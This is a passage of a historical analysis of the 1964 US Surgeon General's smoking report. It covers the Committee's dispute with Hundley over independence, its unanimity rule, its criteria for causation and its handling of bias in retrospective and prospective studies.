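Liggett and Myers was much more forthcoming. Its contractor, Arthur D. Little, which Fieser had advised, prepared nine volumes for the Committee, and Charles Kensler presented them on 3 May 1963. They showed that cigar tar and cigarette tar were about equally likely to cause skin cancer in mice. Filters reduced the tar from each cigarette but apparently did not make the remaining tar less carcinogenic. Some additives seemed to reduce the danger to animals, but Kensler gave no data on whether any company used them for that purpose. He also presented no studies of whether filters benefited smokers or whether people smoked more when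 they switched to filtered cigarettes.

The members were disappointed because they wanted to know about disease in people. They asked the PHS to try again, but according to LeMaistre and colleagues, the companies sent nothing more and Arthur D. Little took back all nine volumes. Guthrie remembered the industry as more cooperative, and called its information comprehensive except on some additives, which the companies treated as trade secrets. Later in the same interview, though, he said that the companies had withheld information and that "we don't know to this day" about some of it.

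The Committee could not demand documents, so it could not conclude from nine volumes on tar, filters and mice that the companies had never studied smokers. This limit mattered more for additives and filters, which the companies knew more about than anyone else, than for lung cancer, where the main evidence came from population studies that the companies had not run.

Hundley had suggested hearings where the members could question Hammond, Berkson and the industry. The members held none, agreeing instead to read whatever people with firm positions sent in writing. This kept the argument from becoming a public contest between the two sides, but it also meant the members questioned few company scientists in person.

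### The confrontation of 4 May

Terry had told the public to expect a report in about six months. In private he told the members they had no time limit. He repeated this in January and on 9 March, when he said he wanted a good job "no matter how long it takes". Later that day Hundley said the members were unlikely to approve a final version before the end of 1963. They agreed, and made that their tentative target.

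On 4 May, the day after Kensler's presentation, the members arrived to find no agenda and no observers, and all the staff except Hamill had to leave. LeMaistre and colleagues write that Hundley then said they urgently needed to finish and gave them two choices. PHS staff could write the report for the members to approve, or the members could stop their inquiry, write up what they had and sign it. He would not explain the hurry or say whether Terry knew about it. The Committee did not yet have a chapter on cancer, Cochran had not finished combining the large prospective studies, and the meeting at Saratoga Springs on what the members meant by "cause" was a month away.

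The members told Hundley and Hamill to leave and talked for about an hour and a half. They called Hundley back alone, got no further explanation, sent him out again and voted unanimously to reject both choices. Bayne-Jones then told him that either the Committee would control the study, the conclusions and the timing, or all ten members would resign that day and explain why at a press conference. Hundley accepted these terms.

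LeMaistre and Farber were both in the room, but they wrote about forty years later, and only their account includes the threat to resign. They quote two earlier, milder recollections. Bayne-Jones said in 1966 that Hundley had been worried about slow progress and that the members had wanted to talk privately. He had then given Hundley a summary that was "in a way a declaration of independence". He also remembered Hundley saying that the staff would write the report if the Committee could not, which "would have been fatal". Hamill, interviewed in 1969, recalled much the same choice but remembered Hundley demanding a report by the end of the year, not an immediate stop.

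Hundley's minutes mention neither the two choices nor any threat. They record that the members talked without the staff and that the end of the year seemed a reasonable target. LeMaistre and colleagues call the minutes sanitised, and if Hundley had just lost an argument with his own committee, he had an obvious reason to leave it out. But the minutes fit Hamill's version of the deadline, and Hamill had no reason to protect Hundley or Terry, who he thought had betrayed the Committee. Schuman, who was also present, wrote in 1981 that the PHS had completely respected the Committee's independence.

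We can be fairly sure that Hundley threatened to have the staff write the report and that the members refused. They probably threatened to resign, since two of them remembered the threat and it fits their anger. It is less certain that Hundley wanted them to stop at once, because they may have misunderstood him or the story may have become more dramatic over the years.

Nobody has established who was pressing Hundley. Hamill said Hundley had told him about pressure from the White House. Hamill suspected that it began with the tobacco companies or with the Democratic National Committee, which might have wanted the news to fade before the 1964 election. Guthrie, who arrived after the quarrel, recalled that the pressure for speed came mainly from the health charities that had asked for a study and feared the PHS was moving too slowly. He remembered "extremely little" other pressure. Guthrie's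 explanation is simpler, because the charities openly wanted a verdict and the companies had usually benefited from delay.

Hamill may also have caused some of the alarm. He had been asking members about a more ambitious study that would take perhaps another 18 months, and had tried to raise the idea with Hundley. That delay would have put the release in the middle of the presidential campaign, so Hundley had good reason to want a firm date.

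The dispute over timing soon ended. On 22 May a reporter asked Kennedy when the report would appear, and he said "very soon". A week later Anthony Celebrezze, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told Kennedy that it would be ready by the end of the year. In July the members heard that Terry had approved their May decisions. If he had read only Hundley's minutes, he may not have known what they had been arguing about.

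### A new director and a guarded basement

The members now controlled the study, but they still relied on a small and tired staff. Hamill went on medical leave in August without handing over his work. Donald Shopland told the Cancer History Project that Mildred Bull, whom the PHS had hired as Hamill's secretary, knew how everything worked and kept the project going.

Terry asked Guthrie, who ran the PHS's chronic disease division, to take over. Guthrie was reluctant and asked for "essentially a blank check on resources". Terry agreed, and Guthrie brought in people from across the PHS and from other agencies. Hamill had struggled for months to get enough staff, but the PHS could evidently find people once the Surgeon General insisted.

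Guthrie also made the work much more secret. He had heard that somebody was offering a reward to the first reporter to break the story, and he dismissed his chief information officer for letting a *Time* photographer into the office. Then tobacco shares fell on a rumour, supposedly from his staff, that the report would be unfavourable. A Securities and Exchange Commission official warned him that staff who tried to manipulate the market could be in serious trouble.

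The staff worked in the sub-basement of the National Library of Medicine, which the government had built as a bomb shelter, and Guthrie obtained round-the-clock guards for it. He took drafts at night to the print shops of different federal departments, ran off twenty copies and carried away the waste paper. Secrecy protected the stock market and let the members weaken or strengthen a conclusion between drafts without having to defend the change in the newspapers.

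### Ten signatures and no minority report

The members had agreed to issue no minority report. Each had to accept every conclusion and, according to LeMaistre and colleagues, every word. Guthrie described the same rule and said that when the members could not agree on a statement, they would "back off" to one they could all accept.

Such a rule usually favours caution. Suppose that six members think smoking is the main cause of a disease, three think it is one cause among several, and one thinks it is only associated with the disease. All ten can sign a statement that smoking is associated with the disease, because the nine who think it is a cause also accept the association. At least one member would refuse to sign anything stronger. Unless the others can persuade him, the most doubtful member determines how strong the report's conclusion can be.

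The fight over the cancer chapter turned out differently. Burdette's draft presented inherited factors as a possible major cause of lung cancer. Schuman thought the population studies ruled this out, and he told a few colleagues and staff that he would resign unless the draft changed. He then took 30 days away from the University of Minnesota, from mid-August to mid-September, and rewrote large parts of the chapter in Bethesda. Burdette gave way, but he was so discouraged that he also thought of resigning. Bayne-Jones described the quarrel in 1966, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from memories recorded decades later. The quarrel shows that a member willing to resign could use the need for unanimity to block a weak conclusion as well as a strong one.

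The more cautious members prevailed on whether nicotine was addictive and whether smoking caused emphysema. Guthrie denied that the Committee had left anything out to reach unanimity. He said that the members had kept working until they found language that satisfied them all, although softening the language to reach agreement can also leave something out.

The rule made the firm conclusions more convincing, because readers knew that even the most sceptical of the ten members had accepted them. But it made the cautious conclusions harder to interpret, because readers could not tell whether the evidence was weak or one member had held out against a firmer conclusion.

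### Leaving the action to others

The members were uneasy about judging the hazard without saying what to do about it. At the first meeting they asked what the PHS would do if they found that tobacco was a major cause of disease. Hundley replied that its main tool was public education, and that he could not think of any legislation it would seek. They asked what the point was of Phase II if so little was likely to follow. In January Terry had to reassure them about Celebrezze, who had said publicly that the federal government should not tell citizens to stop smoking.

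The members still accepted the limit. When Hundley advised them not to address advertising, labelling, taxation or the production of different kinds of tobacco, Farber agreed that "we have no business in those areas at all". Keeping policy separate from the evidence made agreement easier, because a member could accept that cigarettes caused cancer without supporting a tax on them. Opponents also found it harder to claim that the members had distorted the evidence to justify a policy.

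The drawback was that ten people who had spent a year on the evidence did not tell the government how to use it. The Royal College had proposed measures along with its verdict, but the Committee's verdict would come without any because Phase II still had no plan. Guthrie recalled that officials later spent months negotiating the wording and size of a warning label, and that politicians from tobacco states kept his smoking and health unit short of money. If the Committee had made specific recommendations, the industry would probably have fought them just as hard, but the health agencies would have had a plan to defend from the first day.

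The Committee did not keep entirely to Phase I. Guthrie remembered that it asked the Surgeon General to take appropriate action without defining that action. It therefore answered the question Hundley had asked at the first meeting, which the members had disliked, but only after studying the evidence.

Because the Committee was advisory, Terry did not have to accept its findings, and in return the members did not have to show him a draft. LeMaistre and colleagues say that the Committee released the report directly to the public without clearance from any part of the government, and that Terry formally accepted it without changes more than two weeks later. Hundley wrote in his May minutes that the draft would go to Terry for comment, but LeMaistre and colleagues insist that the members never agreed to this and that it never happened.

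They also say that Terry did not see a copy until the day of the release. They are the only witnesses to this, and the claim is a little surprising because the printed volume contains a foreword by Terry, though he could have written it without reading the chapters. The PHS as a whole certainly knew what the report would say, since Guthrie and his staff handled the drafts, but the members did not need the government's approval.

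No official could soften a sentence under this arrangement, but the government could have disowned the whole report. If Terry had rejected it, his department could have described it as the opinion of ten outsiders who were not experts on smoking. Hamill wrote to LeMaistre in 2007 that "the responsibility was yours and no one else's". The members would have had to answer for any mistakes in a report written by the PHS staff, so they had a strong personal reason to refuse one.

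## What did the Committee mean by "cause"?

The members had insisted on taking responsibility for every word of their report, and "cause" was the word most likely to start an argument. Whenever earlier reviewers had used it, the tobacco industry had replied that they had found only a statistical association. Michael Shimkin of the National Cancer Institute joked that the new panel was the "Flat Earth Committee", because it would examine all the evidence that the world was round and all the evidence that it was flat, and then conclude that it was round. To achieve more than its predecessors, the Committee had to explain how to tell whether an association was causal.

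### A standard designed for germs

Koch's postulates, named after the German bacteriologist Robert Koch, were already a famous standard of proof in medicine, but they were meant for infections. Textbooks usually list four conditions. Investigators must find the microbe in every case of the disease, grow it in a pure culture, produce the same disease by introducing it into a susceptible host, and then find it again in that host.

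Smoking meets none of the four conditions. Some people who have never smoked die of lung cancer, so smoking is not present in every case. Smoke is a mixture of chemicals, so it cannot be grown in a dish. Researchers could not ethically make people smoke to see whether they developed cancer, and the animals that inhaled smoke had not developed the usual human kind of lung cancer. Most people who chose to smoke never got lung cancer. The last condition makes little sense for a disease that may appear decades after the first cigarette.

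LeMaistre and colleagues say the industry spent years using the postulates to argue that smoking did not cause disease. They give no example, so the safer claim is that the industry wanted proof of this kind. In 1957, Clarence Cook Little pointed to the failed animal experiments, in effect asking scientists to meet the third condition.

Insisting on this was strange, because bacteriologists themselves had not always met the conditions. Koch never set them out as rules, according to *Common sense, proper training and sound reasoning* (2008). His colleague Friedrich Löffler wrote them down as three steps in 1884, and they seem to have mattered little in later research. Many infectious agents cannot satisfy them, as *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* points out. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in the study of British physicians,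 gave the related example of the meningococcus, a bacterium that causes meningitis but makes relatively few of its carriers ill.

The postulates work best when one agent is enough to produce a disease. At a meeting in Toronto in May 1963, the members heard about an agent that was not enough on its own. Philippe Shubik, a cancer researcher from Chicago, had put benzopyrene, one of the chemicals in cigarette smoke, into the windpipes of hamsters, and none of them developed lung cancer. When he first ground it together with iron oxide dust, a fairly high proportion did. Anyone who tested benzopyrene alone would have concluded that it was harmless to the hamster's lung.

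### Three levels of judgment

The Committee explained its approach in *Criteria for Judgment*, the three-page third chapter of the 1964 report. It described making judgments at three levels. Members first decided whether a study was sound, based on its design, its controls, and the investigators' competence and freedom from bias. They then decided whether the investigators had interpreted their data correctly, and finally what the Committee itself should conclude.

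Separating a study's data from its author's interpretation was useful because most authors in the field had taken sides. A member could accept figures from Hammond or from a sceptic without accepting what either thought they proved. But the Committee did not describe its standards for each level in detail. It thought this unnecessary because all the members were trained scientists and the "strenuous debates" at meetings had filled any gaps in their training. That would not reassure a reader who had not attended the debates and wanted to know why the Committee trusted one study more than another.

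When it evaluated studies of populations, the Committee first asked whether an association existed, and only then whether it was causal. On the second question, it wrote, "Statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship in an association."

The invented example of city and country smokers shows why this is right. If smokers and non-smokers had faced the same risk, chance would produce a gap in deaths as large as the one in that table less than once in a million tries. A statistician could therefore rule out chance, but could not tell from the calculation that city air was killing the smokers. Someone would have to think of city air as a possible cause and check whether it explained the gap.

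The Committee agreed with what the tobacco industry had been saying for a decade, that statistics alone cannot prove causation. The industry treated this as the end of the argument, but the Committee took it to mean that someone had to make a judgment that went "beyond any statement of statistical probability".

### Factor, determinant or cause

The members argued about the word "cause" at several meetings, usually when they had studied the data on a disease and were deciding how to phrase a conclusion. They considered "factor" and "determinant" as alternatives.

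The Committee thought "factor" could mean any source of variation, whether or not it was a cause. For example, lung cancer rates differed between town and country, but nobody thought that location itself could damage the lungs. The Committee used "determinant" for a factor without which the others have no effect, and suggested that hormones can be one in breast cancer. Calling smoking a determinant would have overstated its role, since people who have never smoked also get lung cancer. "Cause" was the word most people already used, and the Committee thought it could convey "a significant, effectual, relationship" between an agent and a disease.

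The members added that none of them used the word "cause" in an absolute sense. They wrote that no member was "so naive" as to think a disease has a single cause. They saw disease as the net result of many actions and counteractions, and recognised that several factors often have to be present together.

This explains why the Committee chose the word more than it defines what the word meant. "Effectual" means roughly "producing an effect", so as a definition of "cause" it is nearly circular. The Surgeon General's *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference* (2004) acknowledged that the Committee could neither define the word precisely nor replace it. It offered a clearer definition, that an exposure is a cause if, without it, some of the cases would not occur or would occur later in life. Hill had used a similar test in 1965, when he wrote that what mattered for prevention was whether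 changing the exposure would change how often people fell ill. The Committee probably had something like this in mind too, because Phase II was supposed to decide whether to do anything about smoking, and reducing smoking would be pointless if the number of cases stayed the same.

The wording of the conclusions was also less exact than it looked. The Committee said it had deliberately chosen the phrases "a cause", "a major cause", "a significant cause" and "a causal association" to affirm its members' conviction. But it did not say how these phrases differed, and it did not always use them. It clearly called smoking "the most important of the causes of chronic bronchitis" in the United States, but it called smoking "a significant factor in the causation of laryngeal cancer", even though it had considered the word "factor" too vague.

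A phrase such as "a major cause" can describe how many people an exposure harms or how sure the Committee's members are that it harms anyone. A rare industrial chemical, for example, might be known to cause lung cancer but account for very few deaths. The Surgeon General's 2004 report therefore graded the evidence for causation in four categories, from sufficient to suggestive of no causal relationship, and dealt with the number of cases separately. The 1964 report would have been easier to interpret if the Committee had done the same.

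### The smoker who stays well

A man may smoke two packs a day from the age of 16 and die at 90 with no sign of cancer, while a woman who has never smoked dies of lung cancer at 60. Such cases don't disprove the link with smoking, though people often cite them as if they did. The Committee knew of cases like the woman's. At the Toronto meeting, the pathologist Doris Herman showed slides of a lung tumour from a woman with no history of smoking. The others wanted to know how common such tumours were, but nobody had the data.

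The Committee's claim was about how many people in a population get lung cancer. The man is not a counterexample, because the Committee did not claim that smoking always leads to the disease. Nor is the woman, because it did not claim that nothing else does. Among the heaviest smokers in the study of British physicians, lung cancer killed 166 per 100,000 a year. If smoking accounts for the whole excess over non-smokers, about 159 of those deaths, or 96 per cent, would not have happened that year without cigarettes. But more than 99.8 per cent of the heaviest smokers did not die of lung cancer that year.

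A later model by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman helps explain how both figures can be true. As Lucas and McMichael describe it in *Association or causation*, a disease can have many component causes, which produce it only in certain combinations. For example, lung cancer might develop in anyone who smokes and has trait A, and also in anyone who breathes a certain dust and has trait B. The man smoked but did not have trait A, while the woman had trait B and worked in the dust. Smoking is still a cause of the disease, because many people with trait A would have escaped it if they had not smoked.

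In this example, trait A is also a cause. The Committee could therefore call smoking a cause and still accept that heredity made some smokers more vulnerable than others. It could not accept the strong form of the constitutional hypothesis, in which the inherited trait does all the harm. If that were true, taking away smokers' cigarettes would not save anyone from lung cancer. Heredity can play a role in both theories, so the fact that lung cancer runs in some families would not show which one is right.

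This way of thinking about cause can show that about 159 of the 166 deaths were due to smoking, but not which ones. A doctor treating a heavy smoker for lung cancer could say that cigarettes had very probably caused it, but could not rule out that it would have developed anyway.

### Five criteria and no scoring rule

The Committee used five criteria to decide whether an association was causal. Chapter 3 lists them by name and refers readers to the lung cancer chapter for details.

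| Criterion | Meaning | A result that would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Different investigators find the association at different times and in different circumstances | Only one research group can find it |
| Strength | The relative risk is large | Smokers have 1.1 times the non-smokers' rate |
| Specificity | The exposure is associated with this disease much more than with others | Smokers have the same excess of every disease |
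| Temporal relationship | The exposure comes before the disease | People take up smoking after the disease has begun |
| Coherence | The known facts about the disease fit the idea that the exposure causes it | The disease becomes commonest where people smoke least |

The Committee warned that none of the five criteria was "an all-sufficient basis for judgment". It did not say whether any of them was necessary, how many an association had to meet, or what to do when they gave conflicting results. It also gave no minimum relative risk.

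Suppose ten studies of one disease all find that smokers have twice the usual rate. Of ten studies of another disease, six find eight times the usual rate and four find no difference. The first disease's association with smoking is more consistent, but the second's is stronger. Two careful Committee members could disagree about which association was more likely to be causal, and Chapter 3 would not settle their disagreement.

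The criteria are not equally important, either. Lucas and McMichael follow Rothman and his colleague Sander Greenland in treating only the temporal relationship as strictly necessary, since a cause cannot come after its effect. The other criteria can mislead in both directions. A strong association may be due to a confounder, and a weak one may be causal. Specificity is probably the least reliable. Hill pointed out that milk could spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid, so before anyone knew about bacteria, strictly requiring specificity would have meant rejecting milk as a cause. Joseph Berkson relied on the same requirement when he objected that smoking was associated with too many unrelated diseases.

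Phillips and Goodman complained in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (2004) that teachers present Hill's list as a checklist, without any method for deciding whether each criterion is met or how to reach a final assessment. The objection applies at least as well to the Committee's list. In the Committee's defence, any fixed threshold would have been arbitrary in 1963, and the industry could have attacked it. But without a rule, a panel can lean on whichever criteria suit its conclusion. Parascandola and colleagues found that the Committee did not mention all five criteria for every disease it judged. They still considered the list a major advance on reviews without explicit criteria, such as the Royal College's, because readers could see which considerations the Committee thought relevant.

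### A list on a cigarette wrapper

The Committee did not say in Chapter 3 where the criteria came from. The usual account comes from Peter Hamill, the Committee's medical coordinator. He had taken on the problem of causation and recruited Cochran and Schuman to help. They consulted epidemiologists for several months without finding an answer that satisfied them. In June 1963 Hamill arranged a three-day retreat at Saratoga Springs, New York. Cochran had to cancel at the last minute, so Schuman was the only Committee member there. The other participants were a medical statistician from the University of Pennsylvania and Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist at Berkeley.

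At dinner on the last day, according to Hamill, Stallones wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper of a pack of Lucky Strikes: consistency, strength, specificity and coherence. He asked, "isn't this what we've been talking about?" The others agreed and added the temporal relationship. The full Committee later debated the list and adopted it unanimously.

LeMaistre and colleagues take the story from a letter that Hamill wrote in May 2006, almost 43 years after the dinner. Hamill no longer had the wrapper, which he last remembered having in his shirt pocket. Parascandola and his co-authors found nothing in the Committee's official records that added to its published reasoning about causation. There is no particular reason to doubt that Stallones wrote out the list, and Hamill had little to gain by crediting somebody else. But one man's memory after four decades is weak evidence for the exact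 wording or for who suggested what.

Hamill's larger claim, that the criteria had "revolutionized the field of epidemiology", is harder to accept because epidemiologists had been publishing on the problem for years. LeMaistre and his co-authors also describe the criteria as new, but Parascandola and colleagues conclude that they had come up in the debates of the 1950s and that earlier reviews of smoking had applied similar ones. Jacob Yerushalmy had criticised a well-known comparison of diet and heart deaths between countries, and Yerushalmy and Palmer (1959) followed with *On the methodology of investigations of etiologic factors in chronic diseases*, which Hamill had found especially valuable. Abraham Lilienfeld published comments on their paper the same year. Greenland's collection of classic papers, *Evolution of Epidemiologic Ideas*, includes further comments by Philip Sartwell from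 1960 and a 1954 paper by Jerome Cornfield on statistics and proof in medicine.

The earlier arguments about smoking support this. Burney had appealed to consistency, other scientists who blamed cigarettes had appealed to strength, and the Royal College's check for contradictory facts was close to a test of coherence. Even in Hamill's account, Stallones offered the list as a summary of what the group had been discussing. He seems to have contributed a short list that ten people from different fields could remember and use. The list also drew on the work of researchers whom the public-position rule had kept off the Committee, including Lilienfeld and Cornfield.

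Hamill also claimed, in a 1997 letter to a journal, that Hill "borrowed our criteria and smoothed them over" for his address in January 1965. Hill cited the 1964 report, credited the Committee by name with the term "coherence", and included all five of its criteria among his nine. But he had been thinking about smoking and lung cancer for more than fifteen years, and had published on observation and experiment in 1953. He also added a dose-response gradient, plausibility, experiment and analogy, and rejected hard-and-fast rules. He may have taken more than one term from the Committee, but Hamill's letter is not enough to show that he got the other four criteria from its list.

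A more serious question is whether the Committee chose its criteria to fit a verdict it had already reached. Parascandola and colleagues call the criteria pre-stated, and the members did adopt them before agreeing on their conclusions. But by June 1963 the members had been reading the evidence for seven months, and only weeks earlier those at the Toronto meeting had agreed that cigarette smoke produced the cell changes that lead to lung cancer. At Saratoga Springs the group tried out the list first on smoking and lung cancer, then on several known causes of other chronic diseases, and recommended it because it worked.

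Writing the criteria down at the first meeting would have been safer, but few members then knew enough about population studies to do it. The group probably did not tailor the list to cigarettes, since it was so general and so similar to what others had already published. The Committee also adopted it before all the evidence was in. Hammond's new study of more than a million Americans did not reach the members until September, and it could still have contradicted the earlier studies.

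## What evidence did the Committee gather, and how did it check for bias?

The Committee based its verdict on lung cancer on 29 retrospective studies, seven prospective studies, and laboratory work on human tissue and animals. It ran no studies of smokers itself. Hammond's new study agreed with the earlier ones, but studies can agree because they share a flaw, so the members also had to work out how much of the result shared flaws could explain.

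### Twenty-nine studies of patients

In the earliest retrospective study, the investigator compared 86 lung cancer patients with 86 apparently healthy people of the same ages and found significantly more heavy smokers among the patients. Researchers published three more such studies over the next ten years and another 25 from 1950 onwards. The Committee summarised them in *Cancer*, the ninth chapter of its report. Its tables cover 29 studies, although LeMaistre and colleagues put the number at 37.

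Every study that included men found more heavy smokers among the lung cancer patients than in the comparison group, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference in any of them. The patients also included fewer non-smokers, although in one study that difference was very small. The only inconsistent result came from a study in which heavy smokers and non-smokers were both more common among the women with lung cancer than in the comparison group. Half of the female patients in that study had not responded.

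A retrospective study compares the past smoking of people who have a disease with that of people who don't, so it cannot directly measure how often smokers get the disease. Jerome Cornfield had shown how to estimate the relative risk from such a study. Suppose that 95 of 100 patients smoked, compared with 70 of 100 people without the disease. There are then 19 smokers for each non-smoker among the patients, and about 2.3 for each non-smoker in the comparison group. Dividing 19 by 2.3 gives an estimated relative risk of about 8.

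This works for a rare disease if the patients are typical of everyone who has it and the comparison group is typical of everyone else. A comparison group that isn't typical can create a false risk or hide part of a real one. For example, if the investigators had chosen theirs from a ward full of smokers with bronchitis, 80 of the 100 might have smoked, and the estimate would have fallen to less than 5.

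The Committee listed estimates of this kind from nine studies. Most of those for smokers as a whole were between 4.6 and 13.8. One of the later studies, by William Haenszel, found a relative risk of 4.1 for men who smoked up to a pack a day and 16.6 for those who smoked more. The estimates vary too much to give a precise figure, but they all point to a large effect.

The investigators had chosen their patients and asked their questions in different ways, and the Committee thought this made their agreement more impressive. This is reasonable, since one team's mistake would not affect the others. But all the teams had asked about smoking after the patients fell ill, and a patient who suspects that cigarettes made him ill may remember smoking more than he did.

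An early finding from Doll and Hill's retrospective study also seemed odd. The lung cancer patients were no more likely to inhale than the comparison group, although people who inhale should get the disease more often if smoke causes it. Four later studies of men did find a link with inhaling, but in one of them the difference between inhalers and non-inhalers almost disappeared among the heaviest smokers.

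### Seven studies that waited for deaths

A prospective study avoids the problem of memory because the investigators ask about smoking before they know who will fall ill. The Committee described the seven large ones it knew of in *Mortality*, the eighth chapter of its report. Together, these studies covered about 1.1 million men.

| Men studied | Investigators | Number | Enrolment began | Months followed | Deaths from all causes | Lung cancer mortality ratio, cigarette smokers |
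|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British doctors | Doll and Hill | 34,000 | October 1951 | 120 | 4,534 | 20.2 |
| White men in nine US states | Hammond and Horn | 188,000 | January 1952 | 44 | 11,870 | 10.0 |
| US veterans with government life insurance | Dorn | 248,000 | January 1954 | 78 | 24,519 | 12.0 |
| Men in nine California occupations | Dunn, Linden and Breslow | 67,000 | November 1953 | About 48 | 1,714 | 15.9 |
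| California members of the American Legion | Dunn, Buell and Breslow | 60,000 | May 1957 | About 24 | 1,704 | 4.9 |
| Canadian veterans | Best, Josie and Walker | 78,000 | September 1955 | 72 | 9,070 | 11.7 |
| Men in 25 US states | Hammond | 448,000 | October 1959 | About 22 | 11,612 | 9.6 |

Hammond and Horn had already finished and published their study. The other six teams gave the Committee their latest unpublished figures, so it could analyse many deaths that no journal had yet reported. But readers could not check these figures against published papers, and the Committee had to trust investigators, several of whom had publicly blamed cigarettes.

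Cochran, the statistician who handled the overall death rates, was a smoker and had spent much of his career studying flaws in sampling. *William Gemmell Cochran* (Hansen and Mosteller, 1987) describes an early experiment in which twelve trained observers tried to pick representative samples of plants by eye. Cochran analysed the results and found that none had succeeded. He later chaired the committee of statisticians that reviewed Alfred Kinsey's research on male sexual behaviour, which also depended on who was willing to answer questions.

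None of the seven groups was a random sample of the population. For the two American Cancer Society studies, one in nine states and the other in 25, volunteers recruited men by asking people they knew. The Committee attached importance only to results that the studies generally confirmed, so a fault in one study could not produce a conclusion by itself. It did not try to grade the studies by quality.

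### How to calculate a mortality ratio

Older men die more often than younger men, so a fair comparison of smokers and non-smokers has to allow for age. The Committee took the death rate of non-smokers in each five-year age group and applied it to the smokers of that age. This gave the number of deaths expected if smokers died at the same rate as non-smokers. The Committee then divided the smokers' actual number of deaths by this expected number to get the mortality ratio.

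Suppose lung cancer kills 10 per 100,000 non-smokers a year at ages 55 to 59, and 20 per 100,000 at ages 60 to 64. A study follows 200,000 smokers in the younger group and 100,000 in the older group for a year. At non-smokers' rates, 20 smokers in each group would die of lung cancer, or 40 in all. If 400 die of it, the mortality ratio is 10.

Across the seven studies, 1,833 cigarette smokers died of lung cancer, against an expected 170.3, a ratio of 10.8. The Committee compared this ratio with those for other causes of death and other kinds of smoker.

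| Group and cause of death | Studies | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Mortality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette smokers, all causes | 7 | 15,653.9 | 26,223 | 1.68 |
| Cigarette smokers, lung cancer | 7 | 170.3 | 1,833 | 10.8 |
| Smokers of cigarettes and other tobacco, lung cancer | 3 | 60.9 | 510 | 8.4 |
| Former cigarette smokers, lung cancer | 4 | 30.4 | 145 | 4.8 |
| Pipe and cigar smokers, lung cancer | 5 | 65.2 | 113 | 1.7 |

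Because adding the deaths together gives the largest studies the most influence, the Committee also reported the median of the seven ratios for cigarette smokers, which was 11.7. Lung cancer had the highest ratio of any cause of death in all seven studies, but it accounted for only about 16 per cent of the extra deaths because it was much rarer than heart disease.

The risk rose steeply with the amount smoked. Among US veterans, the ratio was 5.2 for men who smoked less than half a pack a day, 9.4 for half a pack to a pack, 18.1 for one to two packs, and 23.3 for more than two packs. In the nine-state study, the ratios were 5.8, 7.3, 15.9, and 21.7 for the same amounts.

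The figures for former smokers were harder to interpret, because some men quit when they become ill. In the 25-state study, more than 60 per cent of the men who had quit within the past year gave a disease or physical complaint as one reason. Men who had just quit usually had higher overall death rates than those still smoking, as one would expect if illness had made many of them quit. The rates then fell the longer men had been off cigarettes.

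Chance could not explain 1,833 deaths when about 170 were expected. It was a problem only for the smaller groups. In the 25-state study, 15 pipe and cigar smokers died of lung cancer when about 9.7 deaths were expected. The Committee calculated that the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.7 to 3.3, so this study alone could not show that pipes and cigars raised the risk. The British ratio of 20.2 for cigarette smokers was also imprecise, because very few of the non-smoking doctors had died of lung cancer.

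Most of the studies also recorded smoking habits only once, so they misclassified some "smokers" who later quit and some "non-smokers" who later started. This made the two groups more alike than their labels suggested, and the Committee thought that on balance it made the ratios too low.

Doctors could have created a false link between smoking and lung cancer by diagnosing the disease more readily in patients they knew smoked. The two American Cancer Society studies asked the certifying doctors for further confirmation of every cancer death, and Doll and Hill did the same whenever a certificate mentioned lung cancer. The other four studies used the death certificates without further checks. At a workshop in April 1963, the Committee had pathologists classify lung tumours without knowing which hospitals the tumours came from. The pathologists mostly agreed on the types, and both main groups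 of tumour were more common among heavy smokers.

### The men who did not answer

Many of the men who received questionnaires did not return them. The response rate was 68 per cent among the British doctors and among the US veterans in 1954, 85 per cent in the California occupations, 57 per cent among the Canadian veterans and 56 per cent in the Legion. The American Cancer Society studies had no meaningful response rate, because the volunteers chose whom to ask.

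The men who took part were unusually healthy. In the 25-state study, the age-adjusted death rate was 12.8 per 1,000 a year among non-smokers, compared with 22.9 among white American men in general. Even men who smoked a pack or more a day had a rate of 19.2. *Mortality* attributes these low rates mainly to the absence of people already seriously ill and to the recruitment of better-off men.

Healthy volunteers do not by themselves produce a false link with smoking, because the comparison can still be fair if sick smokers and sick non-smokers are equally likely to stay out of a study. Non-response bias arises if the difference in health between those who stay out and those who take part is greater among non-smokers than among smokers.

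Joseph Berkson had invented an example to show how this could happen. He imagined a population in which smoking did no harm, and smokers and non-smokers had the same death rate of 3. In both groups, half of those already ill refused to take part in the study. Among healthy people, smokers refused much more often than non-smokers. The smokers who took part were therefore sicker on average than the non-smokers who did, and had a death rate of 2.332, compared with 1.553. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a mortality ratio of 1.5, although the ratio in the whole population was 1.

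Berkson's arithmetic was correct, but his example required very large differences in death rates between people who answered and people who did not. Non-smokers who refused had to die at more than 38 times the rate of non-smokers who took part. The death rate in the example's whole population was 42 per cent higher than among those who answered. In practice, this difference was 5 to 7 per cent among US veterans, and Doll thought it was perhaps 5 to 10 per cent among British doctors. The Committee treated the example as a warning about possible bias rather than an estimate of the actual bias.

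The Committee then made its own calculation in an appendix to *Mortality*. It assumed that 32 per cent of the men had not answered and that the death rate of the whole population was 10 per cent higher than that of the men who answered. In the more extreme version, it also assumed that smokers who did not answer were no sicker than smokers who did, so all the extra illness among the men who did not answer was in non-smokers. The table sets the death rate of non-smokers who answered at 1 and starts from a mortality ratio of 1.7, roughly the figure for all causes of death.

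| Group | Share of the population | Death rate | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers who answered | 34% | 1.000 | Starting point |
| Smokers who answered | 34% | 1.700 | Starting point |
| Smokers who did not answer | 18% | 1.700 | Assumption |
| Non-smokers who did not answer | 14% | 1.865 | Calculation |

The men who answered have an average death rate of 1.35, since half of them smoke. For the whole population to have a rate 10 per cent higher, or 1.485, the men who did not answer must have a rate of about 1.77. If the smokers among them have a rate of 1.7, the non-smokers must have a rate of 1.865. The rate for all non-smokers, whether or not they answered, is then 1.252. Dividing 1.7 by 1.252 gives a corrected mortality ratio of 1.36.

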